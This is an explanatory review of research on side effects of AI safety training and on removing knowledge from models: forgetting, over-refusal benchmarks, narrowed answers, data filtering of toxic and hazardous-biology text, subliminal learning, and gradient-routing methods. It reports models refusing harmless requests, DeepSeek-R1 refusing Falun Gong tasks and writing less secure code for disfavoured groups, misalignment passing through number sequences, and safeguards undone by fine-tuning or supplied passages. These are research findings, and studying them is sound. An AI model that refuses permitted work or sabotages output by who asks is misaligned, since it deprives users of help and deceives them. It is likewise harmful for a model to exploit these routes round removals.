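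Reinforcement learning seems to cause less forgetting than fine-tuning on examples. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, trained a 3-billion-weight Qwen model on mathematics, chemistry and the use of software tools in both ways, with dozens of different settings. At similar accuracy on the new task, the models trained by reinforcement learning kept more of their other abilities. The best predictor of forgetting was

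KL(π₀ ‖ π), averaged over prompts from the new task,

where π₀ is the original model and π the trained one.

To find out why, the researchers used a much smaller problem, in which a network learned to classify pictures of clothes and handwritten digits, then trained further on the digits alone. For an even digit, any even digit counted as a correct answer, so there were many equally good ways to do the task. Ordinary fine-tuning taught the network one arbitrary set of correct labels, while reinforcement learning rewarded any correct answer and let it keep giving the correct answers it already tended to give. The network forgot less about clothes under reinforcement learning. KL divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting here, and for 71% in the language models.

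They then worked out which correct labels were closest to what the network would already have answered. When they fine-tuned the network on those labels, it forgot even less than it had under reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning's advantage therefore came from staying close to the original model, which it does because the model trains on its own answers.

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *Retaining by Doing*, using Llama and Qwen models of up to 8 billion weights. Removing the explicit KL penalty from reinforcement learning made little difference in most cases. Ordinary fine-tuning improved considerably when the model wrote new training answers at the start of each pass through the data. This improvement also fits the finding that the safety tax is smaller when a model has first put the safety data into its own words.

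In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) dispute that a model needs to train on its own answers. They repeated several of these experiments with lower learning rates and smaller batches, so that the model took many small steps instead of fewer large ones. In one case, choosing between two fine-tuned versions of a Qwen model by their tool-use scores would have gained 1 percentage point on tool use and lost 9 points on a collection of older abilities, which included refusing harmful requests. The tool-use test has only 97 questions, so that 1 point is a single question.

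Joshi and colleagues undermine the claim that ordinary fine-tuning must forget more than reinforcement learning, but not the link between forgetting and how far a model moves from its starting point, because small steps also limit that movement. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) notes that GRPO, the usual form of reinforcement learning in these studies, also relies partly on conservative learning rates. However, Chen and colleagues had also tried a lower learning rate, and their fine-tuned models then failed to reach the same performance on the new task, even with more passes through the data. They did not report varying the batch size as well.

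Two further results suggest that the source of the examples matters. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compared models that learned from solutions by a larger Qwen model. A smaller Qwen model forgot much less than a Gemma model from another company, and it even scored higher on a hard science test than the models trained by reinforcement learning. In *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), models that had already been fine-tuned lost almost none of their ability to follow instructions when they were then trained by reinforcement learning. The practical lesson for developers is to change the model's answers no more than the correction requires and to test older abilities while choosing the settings.

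### Refusing what the model could answer

Over-refusal is easier to measure than lost ability. Researchers write harmless prompts that look dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a frozen computer program, and count how many the model refuses. This rate is far higher than in daily use, because almost every prompt in the test is written to look dangerous. Companies also publish refusal rates for their own models, but they usually test on their own prompts, so the rates are hard to compare.

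Sun and colleagues measured false refusals on three such tests and safety on two sets of harmful requests. The table compares several ways of training the same small reasoning model, which has 7 billion weights and learned from DeepSeek-R1's outputs.

| Training | XSTest refusals | OKTest refusals | FalseReject refusals | Average refusals | Safe replies to harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
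| No safety training | 3% | 3% | 8% | 4.7% | 51.7% |
| SafeChain | 0% | 0% | 6% | 2.0% | 59.3% |
| STAR-1 | 30% | 24% | 51% | 35.0% | 94.3% |
| RealSafe-R1 | 61% | 44% | 89% | 64.7% | 97.1% |
| SAVeR², harmful prompts only | 42% | 36% | 65% | 47.7% | 99.0% |
| SAVeR², harmless prompts added | 10% | 18% | 39% | 22.3% | 96.1% |

The models with few false refusals also gave many unsafe answers. But this trade-off can be reduced. Adding harmless prompts to the SAVeR² training more than halved false refusals and lowered safety by 3 points. STAR-1 had more false refusals than that version and was slightly less safe. Some of the improvement on FalseReject may be because the added prompts came from the same collection, but false refusals also fell on the other two tests.

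These figures also show why good mathematics scores do not disprove the complaint about lobotomised models. The 7-billion-weight model's good results in mathematics and programming appear alongside safety scores that match those of the SAVeR² version without the harmless prompts. That version apparently lost less than 1 point of general ability on average while refusing nearly half of the harmless requests in these tests. A user with an innocent question about poisons would have found it much less useful.

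In 2025, developers began to move away from training models to either answer or refuse. With GPT-5, OpenAI introduced safe completions, a method that trains a model to give the most helpful answer it can within safety limits. The older method taught the model to sort requests into allowed and forbidden ones. Someone who asks how much energy it takes to ignite a firework may be a stage technician or someone planning an attack. A partial answer can explain general principles and point to the safety rules without supplying a working design. Sun and colleagues likewise reward a model for adding safe, useful advice when it refuses.

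Partial answers should make a model more useful, but they make over-refusal harder to count. A reply that leaves out the one figure a technician needed may not be counted as a refusal. Researchers have to judge how much of the question the model answered, which takes more work than checking whether it apologised.

### Narrower answers

Preference training can make a model's answers more alike even when the model refuses nothing. In 2023, Robert Kirk and colleagues compared reinforcement learning from human feedback with ordinary fine-tuning on summarising and following instructions. Models trained with reinforcement learning handled unfamiliar prompts better, but their answers to the same prompt were much more similar.

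The usual training objective explains part of this. For a prompt x, reinforcement learning with a KL penalty has an ideal solution, which Chen and colleagues write as

π*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where r is the reward for answer y and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose two opening lines for a poem start out equally likely, and the reward model scores one of them 0.3 higher. With β = 0.1, the favoured line becomes e³, or about 20, times as likely as the other. A slight preference among raters can thus push a perfectly good alternative almost out of sight.

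If every correct answer earns the same reward, as in mathematics, the formula leaves their relative chances unchanged. In practice, training narrows the range of answers more than the formula implies. In the earlier experiments with repeated attempts, some base models could find correct solutions that they no longer found after reinforcement learning. Perhaps training reinforces the solutions that appear in its limited samples and neglects the rest.

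Here too, the missing variety may still be in the model. In 2025, Jiayi Zhang and colleagues traced part of the narrowing to raters' preference for familiar text. Diversity in creative writing rose by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1 when they asked models for several answers, each with a probability, instead of a single answer. A different prompt could not have brought back the alternatives if training had removed them from the weights.

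Less varied answers don't matter when a question has one correct answer, such as the capital of France, but they make a model less useful to a novelist looking for ideas. This narrowing is only loosely connected to suppressing content, since rewarding polite, well-organised answers can cause it even when no subject is forbidden. A developer who stopped training refusals but kept the rest of preference training would probably still see it.

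### DeepSeek and insecure code

A correction might also have side effects where nobody would look for them. The American security software company CrowdStrike reports such a case in *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025). It gave DeepSeek-R1 50 programming tasks and added irrelevant details about the customer, such as a location in Tibet. It tested 121 versions of these details, sent each task five times per version, and had a language model judge how secure the code was. In a check of 85 answers, the model's verdicts on whether code was vulnerable matched a human reviewer's 91% of the time.

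When the prompt included no such details, 19% of the programs had vulnerabilities. When it said the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, 27.2% had severe ones. This is an increase of 8 percentage points, which CrowdStrike describes in relative terms as almost 50%. It also found significantly less secure code when prompts mentioned Uyghurs or Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China.

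The 27.2% figure is uncertain because it comes from only 250 programs, five for each of 50 tasks. If the baseline does too, the two figures are about 2.2 standard errors apart, and chance alone would produce an increase that large in one or two of 120 comparisons. Five attempts at the same task also provide less information than five separate tasks. Chance is a weaker explanation for why the effects appeared for subjects that the Chinese government considers sensitive, so the overall pattern is better evidence than any single percentage.

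CrowdStrike says it lacks the information to establish a cause. It suggests that DeepSeek may have trained the model to follow the Communist Party's line, and that the model came to associate these groups with something bad and then behaved badly in general, as in emergent misalignment. But the model could also have learned these associations from its pretraining text, without any later correction. A smaller Llama model trained on R1's answers often showed even stronger effects. This suggests that such a bias can pass from one model to another through training on answers, but it doesn't explain the bias in R1 itself. To isolate the effect of political training, researchers would need to compare two versions of R1 that differed only in that training.

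An independent group would also have to repeat the experiment. The OECD's *DeepSeek AI Generates Flawed Code for Disfavored Groups* (2025), an AI incident database entry, covers an experiment reported in September 2025, two months before the CrowdStrike report. CrowdStrike ran that experiment too, so it does not count as an independent replication.

CrowdStrike's evidence for refusals is much clearer. DeepSeek-R1 declined to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, whereas Western models almost always wrote it. CrowdStrike ran the published weights without DeepSeek's app, so no outside filter could have blocked the answers. The model had the ability to do the task. In its reasoning, it often wrote a detailed plan for the program, frequently with pieces of code, and then replied that it could not help.

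## Does removing content from the training data make a model less useful?

Data filtering avoids the side effects of later corrections, including the alignment tax, but the deleted text might also have taught the model something useful.

Critics of this kind of filtering, which they call selective curation, make four claims. First, deleting text makes the corpus less varied, so the model learns less in general. Second, a model that wasn't trained on any hateful text can't recognise it. Third, dangerous and useful knowledge overlap, so removing one removes part of the other. Fourth, automatic filters delete some groups' writing more often than others'. These claims are independent, and some are much better supported than others.

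### Less varied text

*A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (Longpre, Yauney and colleagues, 2023) was the first broad measurement of what filters do. The researchers pretrained 28 models with 1.5 billion weights each, varying the age, sources or filtering of the text. Their toxicity filter deleted every document that scored above a chosen threshold on Perspective, an online service that rates how likely a text is to contain insults, threats or obscenity. Their quality filter deleted the documents that looked least like Wikipedia, books and a few selected websites. They then fine-tuned each model to answer questions and tested it on about 30 sets of questions. The table shows results for C4, a large collection of web pages.

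| Filter | Text kept | Change in question answering |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity, mildest | 98% | +0.2% |
| Toxicity, medium | 86% | −1.2% |
| Toxicity, strict | 76% | −2.0% |
| Toxicity, strictest | 61% | −2.7% |
| Reversed: least toxic text deleted | 92% | +1.7% |
| Quality, mildest | 91% | +2.5% |
| Quality, medium | 73% | +1.2% |
| Quality, strictest | 46% | +0.7% |
| Reversed: best text deleted | 73% | −3.1% |

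Losing data does not always make a model worse, since the model improved slightly even when the strictest quality filter removed more than half of the text. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that the toxicity filters may have done harm only because they left less text. But the strict toxicity filter and the medium quality filter kept about the same amount, and the toxicity filter made the model worse while the quality filter made it better.

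The difference probably lies in what the toxicity filter deletes. In C4, documents with high toxicity scores were 2.5 times as long as the others, and toxic text was on average better written than harmless text. In the Pile, a corpus assembled from 22 sources, books, for example, contained the most profanity and sex but also some of the best prose. A filter that deletes novels for their swearing therefore deletes a lot of good writing.

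Removing whole sources from the Pile gave similar results. Removing books, only 7% of the text, lowered question-answering performance by 2.7%, while removing academic papers, 13% of the text, raised it by 0.2%. The largest loss, 4.8%, came from removing Common Crawl, a huge and varied collection of web pages. This even hurt performance on academic questions more than removing the academic papers did, presumably because the web covers much of the same material.

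Variety therefore matters, though these experiments can't show exactly how much. The group trained each model only once, so a difference of 1% may be chance. Removing content does make a model less useful when a broad filter deletes a tenth or more of the corpus because of its tone. This isn't true in general, because some text makes a model worse.

### Recognising what a model has not met

A social media company may want a model that finds hate speech for its moderators. Longpre and colleagues found that stricter toxicity filters made their models worse at this, even though they fine-tuned every model on labelled examples of toxic text. The best models were pretrained on data from which a reversed filter had removed the least toxic documents.

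A model trained on less abusive text recognises abuse slightly less well, but critics usually overstate the effect. In the group's tests, removing Common Crawl from the Pile lowered toxicity detection more than removing any other source. The score fell from 88.7 to 85.3 on one collection of hate speech and only from 90.7 to 89.9 on another. A company could probably recover some of the loss with more labelled examples.

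In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) reason that because direct preference optimization hides toxicity without removing it, letting the model learn the concept properly may be better, so that developers can suppress it more precisely.

Their explanation concerns how a network stores more concepts than it has dimensions. Suppose each concept i corresponds to a direction vᵢ of length 1 in the activations. With more concepts than dimensions, the directions can't all be at right angles, so changing one concept also changes others. The researchers define the entanglement of a concept as its largest overlap with any other:

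Eᵢ = max |vᵢ · vⱼ|, over all j ≠ i.

An entanglement of 0 means that a developer can adjust the concept without changing the others, and 1 means that the concept shares its direction with another. The researchers trained tiny networks, with 12 concepts and 4 dimensions, on artificial sequences. A concept that was rare in the training data was more entangled than the rest, and its entanglement fell as they added examples of it. If toxicity works the same way, a model trained on very clean text will store it in a direction that overlaps with an unrelated concept, and suppressing it will do more damage.

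To test this on language, Li and colleagues pretrained versions of Olmo-1B, an open model with about a billion weights. They kept the amount of clean C4 text constant and added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse, until these made up 0%, 5%, 10%, 15%, 20% or 25% of the data. Probes for toxicity were on average about 1 point more accurate in the 25% model than in the clean one, and a few parts of the network represented toxicity much better.

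The researchers then steered each model as it generated text, by shifting the activations of 30 attention heads away from the toxic direction. The table compares the clean model with the 10% model, which gave the best results. The first two columns of figures are toxicity scores from 0 to 100 on two sets of prompts. The last column is the loss on ordinary web text, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting language.

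| Model and steering | Toxigen | RealToxicityPrompts | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, none | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| Clean, weak | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| Clean, medium | 28.3 | 20.4 | 2.72 |
| Clean, strong | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| 10% 4chan, none | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| 10% 4chan, weak | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| 10% 4chan, medium | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| 10% 4chan, strong | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |

Without steering, the model trained on 4chan text was more toxic than the clean model. With weak steering, it became less toxic than the clean model with the same steering, and its loss hardly rose. On Toxigen, the weakly steered 4chan model was even less toxic than the strongly steered clean model. Its advantage was smaller on the other prompts, where both models reached a toxicity score of about 20, with a loss of 2.65 for the 4chan model and 2.72 for the clean one.

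Strong steering is less attractive than its toxicity scores suggest, because it also makes the model worse at predicting text. Loss rose from 2.62 to 3.23, which means the model gives the correct next token, on average, a little over half its previous probability. Strong steering raised the clean model's loss by less.

The benefit also appeared without steering. After direct preference optimization, the toxicity score on Toxigen was 38.9 for the clean model and 27.5 for the 10% model. There was almost no benefit after ordinary fine-tuning, where the scores were 39.3 and 37.6. An automated search for jailbreaks against the strongly steered models succeeded on 46% of 200 harmful requests with the clean model and 38.5% with the 4chan model, a gap that could be due to chance.

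These models are very small by current standards and were trained on 20 to 26 billion tokens. Their MMLU scores were between 31.2% and 32.8%, not far above guessing, so they are weak evidence about whether toxic text helps or harms general knowledge. Steering became less effective again when the share of 4chan text rose above 10%, and Li and colleagues advise developers to find the right share by experiment. They did not add an equal amount of polite forum chat to another model, which would have shown how much of the effect came from abuse rather than informal writing.

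Steering, like the written rules in ICCU, protects only while the developer controls the weights. Anyone else who has the weights can turn steering off and get a model more toxic than one trained on clean text.

### Whose writing the filters delete

Most of the evidence that filters treat groups unequally comes from earlier research that Longpre and colleagues review. In 2021, Dodge and colleagues examined C4 after filtering and found little English text from American minority communities or from countries such as India and Nigeria. The original C4 filter deleted any document that contained a word from a list of bad words. This rule can't distinguish an insult from a word that a community uses about itself. Perspective is more accurate than a word list, but it also rates some neutral text as toxic, and its ratings reflect the judgments of the people who labelled its training data.

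Gururangan and colleagues found in 2022 that GPT-3's quality filter also tended to favour text from wealthier areas, and that its scores didn't follow factual accuracy or literary acclaim. The quality filters that improved question answering may therefore have drawbacks that don't show up in average scores. For example, a model can get better at answering questions based on Wikipedia but worse at understanding a user who writes in a dialect.

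The evidence supports this premise as a criticism of particular filters, but two findings limit what follows from it. Luccioni and Viviano, who studied C4 in the same year as Dodge and colleagues, found so much remaining hate speech and sexual content that they called for stricter filtering. A crude filter can delete too much harmless text and still miss too much abuse, so the remedy may be a better filter. Correcting the model after training may be no fairer than filtering. According to the review, one study found that a toxicity classifier reduced toxicity more than filtering the data did, and another found that using such a classifier did the most damage to a model's ability to predict the language of underrepresented groups. The bias comes from how developers define toxicity, and it can affect a correction at any stage.

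### Leaving out dangerous biology

Toxic text is spread across the web and has no clear boundary. Knowledge of how to make a pathogen more dangerous is much narrower, so a filter might remove it with less loss of usefulness. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), from the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, tested this in *Deep Ignorance*. They pretrained models with 6.9 billion weights, with and without biology text that could help someone build a weapon.

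Their filter has two stages. The first is a word search for technical terms that rarely occur outside specialist papers. A language model extracted these terms from 15,231 papers in the collection behind the WMDP benchmark, and pruning left 6,178 of them. The search flagged any document containing at least two of the terms, which was 8.42% of the pretraining documents. In the second stage, a small classifier selected which of the flagged documents to delete. Because the word search was enough to clear the other documents, filtering added less than 1% to the computation needed for training.

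The group tried several combinations. The strong filter deleted everything suspicious without using the classifier. The weak filter did the same during the main part of pretraining, which covered 500 billion tokens, but used the classifier in a final phase of 50 billion tokens that contained more science. The fully two-stage filter used the classifier throughout. The filtered models trained on as many tokens as the unfiltered one, so any loss of usefulness would come from the missing content rather than from less training.

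| Filter | Hazardous biology, multiple choice | Hazardous biology, without visible options | MMLU | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.1% |
| Strong | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |
| Weak | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |
| Two-stage throughout | 35.3% | 25.7% | 43.9% | 57.4% |

The biology questions come from WMDP, but the researchers had to fix the test first. Always picking the longest option gave the right answer to 46% of the original questions, and three language models could all answer almost a third of them from the options alone. The first column of figures excludes the questions that all three models could answer this way. For the second column, the researchers never showed the model the options together. They checked which option it assigned the highest probability as a continuation of the question.

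Guessing would score 25% in both columns. Without visible options, the filtered models scored at or near that level. In the multiple-choice version, they scored roughly half as far above guessing as the unfiltered model did, perhaps because comparing the options helped them eliminate some. Extra training on almost 99,000 multiple-choice questions raised the filtered and unfiltered models' scores by about 2 points each, so unfamiliarity with the format does not explain the filtered models' lower scores.

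General ability hardly changed. The apparent gain from the weak filter comes almost entirely from LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. LAMBADA scores seem to be noisy, since O'Brien and colleagues report the unfiltered model's score as 47.1% in one comparison and 51.9% in another. Without LAMBADA, the average is 0.1 points higher with the weak filter than with none, and 0.8 points lower with the strong filter. Filtering deleted about a twelfth of the documents, yet the loss was very small compared with that from the toxicity filters.

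The effect on harmless biology is less certain. On a test set that included ordinary web pages, 56% of the documents the word list flagged were not hazardous. The list contains terms such as "bioinformatics" and "microcephaly", which a medical student or a parent might look up. Losing this knowledge would barely change the general scores, because only four of MMLU's 57 subjects are closely related to the deleted material. Even a complete collapse in all four would lower the total by only one or two points. The researchers measured harmless biology with school and college questions, leaving out virology and medical genomics because these overlap too much with the hazardous questions.

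That omission is reasonable for their purpose, but in making it they concede the critics' point that in some subjects a filter can't remove the dangerous part and keep the rest. Longpre and colleagues found a larger loss of the same kind when they removed every paper in PubMed, a medical database, from the training data, and answers to biomedical questions got 5.8% worse. The critics are therefore right about neighbouring subjects, but the overlap doesn't support the wider claim that the model becomes less useful for programming, law or conversation.

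### Further training on a filtered model

Unlearned models often regain their knowledge after some training on school mathematics. But when O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the filtered models on Wikipedia articles, the models' scores for hazardous biology did not change. The researchers also applied circuit breaking to the unfiltered model. This method pushes the activations for harmful text away from their original directions, much as RMU does, but its protection quickly stopped working under the same harmless training.

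They also trained the models directly on specialist papers about the missing subject, for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. Most earlier safeguards had failed within a few hundred steps. The researchers report that the filtered models resisted more than ten times as long as the models with circuit breaking. Unlike Deeb and Roger's retraining data, these papers cover the tested material itself, so the models should learn it slowly if the knowledge is really absent.

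The protection is still limited. The researchers say that 10,000 steps is not much training, and that anyone able to run a hundred steps could run thousands. They expect that getting the text to train on would be harder than running the training. The WMDP questions and datasets cost over $200,000 to make, and they deliberately leave out the most dangerous information.

A more serious limit on the evidence is that the models were only modestly capable even without filtering. The unfiltered model scored 43.0% on the repaired multiple-choice questions, whereas Llama 3.1 8B, an openly available model of similar size, scored 64.6%. Larger models learn more from rare mentions and may be able to work out a missing fact from related ones. Several leading developers have said that they filter pretraining data for harmful content, but when *Deep Ignorance* appeared, none had published precise details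 of what they removed or how well it worked. Outsiders therefore could not tell whether filtering also had little effect on the usefulness of the largest models.

The group also mixed fabricated biology into the last phase of training, hoping that a misinformed model would be even harder to teach than an ignorant one. On most tests this did not help, and it often raised the scores for hazardous knowledge. The researchers suspect that the false papers made the model familiar enough with the vocabulary to guess better.

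### When the prompt contains the missing information

A filtered model can still use information removed from its training data if the prompt supplies it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of specialist papers and tested models on them with and without the abstract in the prompt. The filtered models did well with the abstract because they had learned enough ordinary language and science to use facts they had never seen in training.

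A model connected to a search engine could look up what its developers left out of the training data, which is a weakness for safety. Circuit breaking helped because it made the models bad at using supplied passages, even those that contained the answer. Combining it with filtering gave the best protection overall, but no model withstood further training and a supplied passage together.

The same result is good news for usefulness. If a filtered model can work with a paper it is given, a vaccine researcher doesn't need a model that memorised the paper. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could connect its model to a restricted library for trusted users only. Refusal training makes it harder to limit access this way, because the knowledge is in the weights for everyone and the model has to judge who is asking. But even with the library, a researcher who doesn't yet know which paper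 matters would get less help from a model that wasn't trained on any of them.

### Knowledge and attitudes

The results on toxicity and biology seem to conflict. Exposure to toxic text makes a model easier to correct, yet filtering out harmful biology text keeps a model safe for longer. O'Brien and colleagues propose that the difference depends on what the filter is meant to prevent. Specialised knowledge is precise, and a model can learn it only from a small set of documents. Toxicity and a willingness to help with harmful requests are what they call propensities, which a model can display without any precise information. Filtering should therefore give lasting protection against specialised knowledge but not against propensities.

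They tested this on two models that Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) had built for *Safety Pretraining*. Both have 1.7 billion weights and were later trained to follow instructions, but only one had trained on data filtered for toxic and harmful text. The filtered model was only slightly harder to turn harmful by fine-tuning than the unfiltered one, and it was considerably more likely to follow examples in the prompt of an assistant complying with harmful requests. Circuit breaking protected both models.

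In *Safety Pretraining*, changing the pretraining data reduced the share of successful attacks from 38.8% to 8.4%, but filtering was only one part of the method. The model did no worse on standard language tests, though over-refusal rose modestly. Maini and colleagues scored web pages for harmfulness and had a language model rewrite harmful material with an explanation. For example, an archive page about a postcard of a 1920 lynching in Duluth, Minnesota, became a conversation in which a parent explains racism to a child. The group produced about 100 billion tokens of such text. They also turned harmful pages into dialogues in which an assistant refuses and explains why, and into articles with a moral lesson. Finally, they marked harmful passages with a special tag so that the model could avoid continuations likely to lead to it.

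Most of this adds text about how to treat bad content instead of hiding it from the model. Maini and colleagues justify this approach with the critics' own argument that deleting unsafe text altogether would lose valuable information. Their result is therefore compatible with the distinction between knowledge and attitudes, although we can't tell from the overall figure how much each part contributed.

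"Alignment Pretraining", a January 2026 study by Cameron Tice and colleagues, including O'Brien, points the same way. The team pretrained 6.9-billion-weight models on different amounts of text about how AI systems behave. Adding invented documents about well-behaved AI lowered the rate of misaligned answers from 45% to 9%, and adding documents about misbehaving AI raised it. Later training weakened the effect but didn't remove it. Pretraining data can shape a model's attitudes quite strongly, and supplying good examples seems to be an effective way to shape them.

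However, filtering does affect a model's attitudes in ordinary use. The models that Longpre and colleagues trained on the most strictly filtered text produced the least toxic output, and Li and colleagues' clean model was less toxic than their others until someone steered the models. But filtering doesn't make a model resistant to someone who wants to bring the behaviour back.

The two cases may then differ mainly in how much an outsider has to supply. A few examples in a prompt are enough to make a model rude or compliant, because it has already learned the words and the examples only have to show how to use them. Someone who wants expert virology from a filtered model has to supply the virology, either in the prompt or in millions of tokens of further training. If this is right, there is no sharp boundary between the two kinds of content. Skill at deceiving people or finding flaws in software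 would fall in between, because a model could learn much of it from novels, manuals and ordinary code. The experiments so far cover toxicity, harmful requests and one area of biology, so they don't show how well filtering would work for such skills.

### Traits that a content filter can't see

Every filter described so far selects documents by their content. In July 2025, Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues described a case where this isn't enough, which they called subliminal learning. They instructed a model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They deleted every answer that contained anything except numbers in the required format, then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model on the rest. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal about 12% of the time before this training and about 60% of the time afterwards.

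The same happened with misalignment. The researchers took a model that had become broadly misaligned after training on insecure code and had it write numbers too. They also removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. A model trained on the remaining sequences gave misaligned answers to almost 10% of open-ended questions, compared with less than 1% for the control models.

A short calculation suggests why this can happen. Suppose both models start from the same weights, and let Δ be the small change that gave the first model its trait. On any given prompts, the two models' outputs then differ by roughly JΔ, where the matrix J describes how the outputs respond to small changes in the weights. If the second model learns to imitate the first by reducing the squared difference, its first step is approximately

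η JᵀJΔ,

where η is the learning rate. The inner product of this step with Δ is η‖JΔ‖², which can't be negative. The second model therefore moves towards the first, or at least not away from it, whatever the prompts are about. Training on numbers can shift it towards owls because the same weights influence both.

Both the calculation and the experimental results depend on the models sharing a starting point. The trait generally failed to pass between models built on different base models. Subliminal learning therefore doesn't threaten filters that screen text written by people, or suggest that a model could learn virology from harmless web pages. It matters when developers train a model on the output of a closely related one, which is common because model-written text is cheap and plentiful. Llama 3.1 8B rewrote the web pages in *Safety Pretraining*, and a different model was trained on them,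 so this risk was probably small. A developer who trains a model on text from an earlier version of it can't rely on reading the text to catch such traits, and would also need to know how that version behaved.

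## Which methods make a removal last?

Data filtering holds up well against further training, but a developer has to decide what to delete before pretraining, and the resulting single model lacks that knowledge for every user. Unlearning can start from a finished model, but it usually leaves the knowledge in the weights. Several newer methods try to combine the lasting effect of filtering with more flexibility. Some make a model store chosen knowledge in weights that the developer can delete later. Others copy an unlearned model's behaviour into fresh weights, or make the unlearning harder for later training to undo.

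### Storing knowledge where a developer can delete it

*Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) proposes controlling which weights store what a model learns. The method multiplies parts of the gradient by numbers, usually 0 or 1, that depend on the text, so that text on a chosen subject changes only chosen weights.

In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) developed this idea into selective gradient masking, or SGTM. In their main experiment, they trained a model with 254 million weights on the English Wikipedia and tried to make its knowledge of biology removable. In each layer, they reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 neurons for biology. Training treats these weights differently depending on how the text is labeled.

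| Text | Reserved weights | All other weights |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as biology | Active, and learn | Active, but do not learn |
| Unlabelled | Active, and learn | Active, and learn |
| Confidently labelled as another subject | Set to zero | Active, and learn |

The method in the last row trains the rest of the network to work without the reserved weights. After training, the developer permanently sets those weights to zero, which removes the biology knowledge stored in them.

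In practice, most of what the model learns from unlabelled biology text still ends up in the reserved weights, even though such text can change every weight, as the middle row shows. Labelled examples make certain neurons respond to biology, so those neurons are also the most active when an unlabelled biology article appears, and a neuron's outgoing weights change in proportion to its activity. As these neurons improve the prediction, less error remains for the other weights to correct. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues had called this effect absorption.

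Shilov and colleagues tested absorption with children's stories in English and Spanish, treating Spanish as the knowledge to remove. They switched off the masking in a trained model and measured how strongly each story would change the weights. Spanish stories mainly changed the reserved weights, and English stories mainly changed the others. But the other weights received only slightly weaker updates from Spanish than from English, so the size of the updates can't fully explain why those weights learned so little Spanish. Shilov and colleagues suspect the direction of the updates matters too.

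They also measured how much knowledge leaked into the other weights. Let n be the number of unlabelled Spanish tokens in training, and m the number of Spanish tokens from which an ordinary model would learn as much Spanish as the SGTM model still has after deletion. Then

leakage = m / n.

With a filter, leakage is 100% by definition, because the model learns normally from everything the filter misses. When a fifth of the Spanish text was unlabelled, the SGTM model trained on 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens but retained only as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000, a leakage of 0.7%. In the largest model tested, with 64 million weights, leakage stayed at or below 2% with up to 40% of the Spanish text unlabelled. Leakage was higher in smaller models. The unlabelled stories were a random sample, but a real classifier tends to miss unusual cases, which may be harder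 for the reserved weights to absorb.

The Wikipedia experiment had more realistic labelling errors. An automatic classifier gave each article a single topic, so an article on medicine could contain plenty of unlabelled biology. Shilov and colleagues compared SGTM with a filter that deleted biology articles and a stricter one that also deleted articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. The table gives each result as a loss of computation, so 99% means that the model predicts text on the subject only as well as an ordinary model trained with 99% less computation. A negative figure means that it does better than an ordinary model trained with the full amount.

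| Method | Biology | Medicine, chemistry, environment | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter: biology | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Filter: biology and related subjects | 96% | 67% | −15% |
| SGTM | 99% | 38% | 5% |

SGTM removed the most biology. It caused a smaller loss in related subjects than the strict filter, but a larger one than the milder filter (38% versus 7%). The filtered models did better on other subjects because the computation saved by filtering was used to train them on more text about those subjects. SGTM slowed general learning by 5% or 6% (the paper gives both figures).

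SGTM's removal held up well when Shilov and colleagues retrained the models on a mixture that was half biology. A model treated with RMU, the unlearning method that scrambles activations, matched the unfiltered model at biology after 50 steps, or 13 million tokens of biology. The SGTM model needed 350 steps and 92 million tokens, the same as the strictly filtered model and slightly more than the mildly filtered one. SGTM's weaker general ability could explain part of this resistance, so they also compared it with filtered models stopped early in training, at about the same general ability. In that comparison, SGTM took about as long as the mildly filtered model but improved at biology faster at the start, so some of the knowledge may have been only superficially removed.

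All these figures measure how well a model predicts text. The models were too small to give useful results on tests such as WMDP, so it is uncertain how far worse prediction reflects a loss of dangerous skills.

### Sixteen versions of one model

A developer could keep the reserved weights for trusted users and delete them for everyone else. The strictest form of SGTM is poorly suited to this because even the complete model learns biology badly. Before deletion, it was only as good at biology as an ordinary model trained with 85% less computation. A looser version matched an ordinary model trained with 30% less computation, and deletion lowered it to the level of one trained with 88% less.

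Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, designed a method for this purpose, called gradient-routed auxiliary modules, or GRAM. The team came mainly from the company AE Studio and worked with Anthropic. GRAM adds a small group of neurons, a module, to every layer for each restricted subject. If E₁ is the layer's main block of neurons and E₂ to E₅ are the modules, the block's output for an input h is

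E₁(h) + m₂E₂(h) + m₃E₃(h) + m₄E₄(h) + m₅E₅(h),

where each m is 1 if the module is on and 0 if it is off. Four switches give 2⁴ = 16 versions of the model from a single training run. With filtering, a developer would have to train sixteen models.

When the model trains on a virology paper, the main block and the virology module are both active. The module always learns from the paper, while the shared weights learn from it only some of the time, about half in the main experiments. This fraction is a compromise because, in tests on children's stories, letting the shared weights learn every time improved performance on the topics the model was meant to keep but also left more of the removed topics in the model. On general text, training occasionally switches on a random module so that the model learns to work with or without it.

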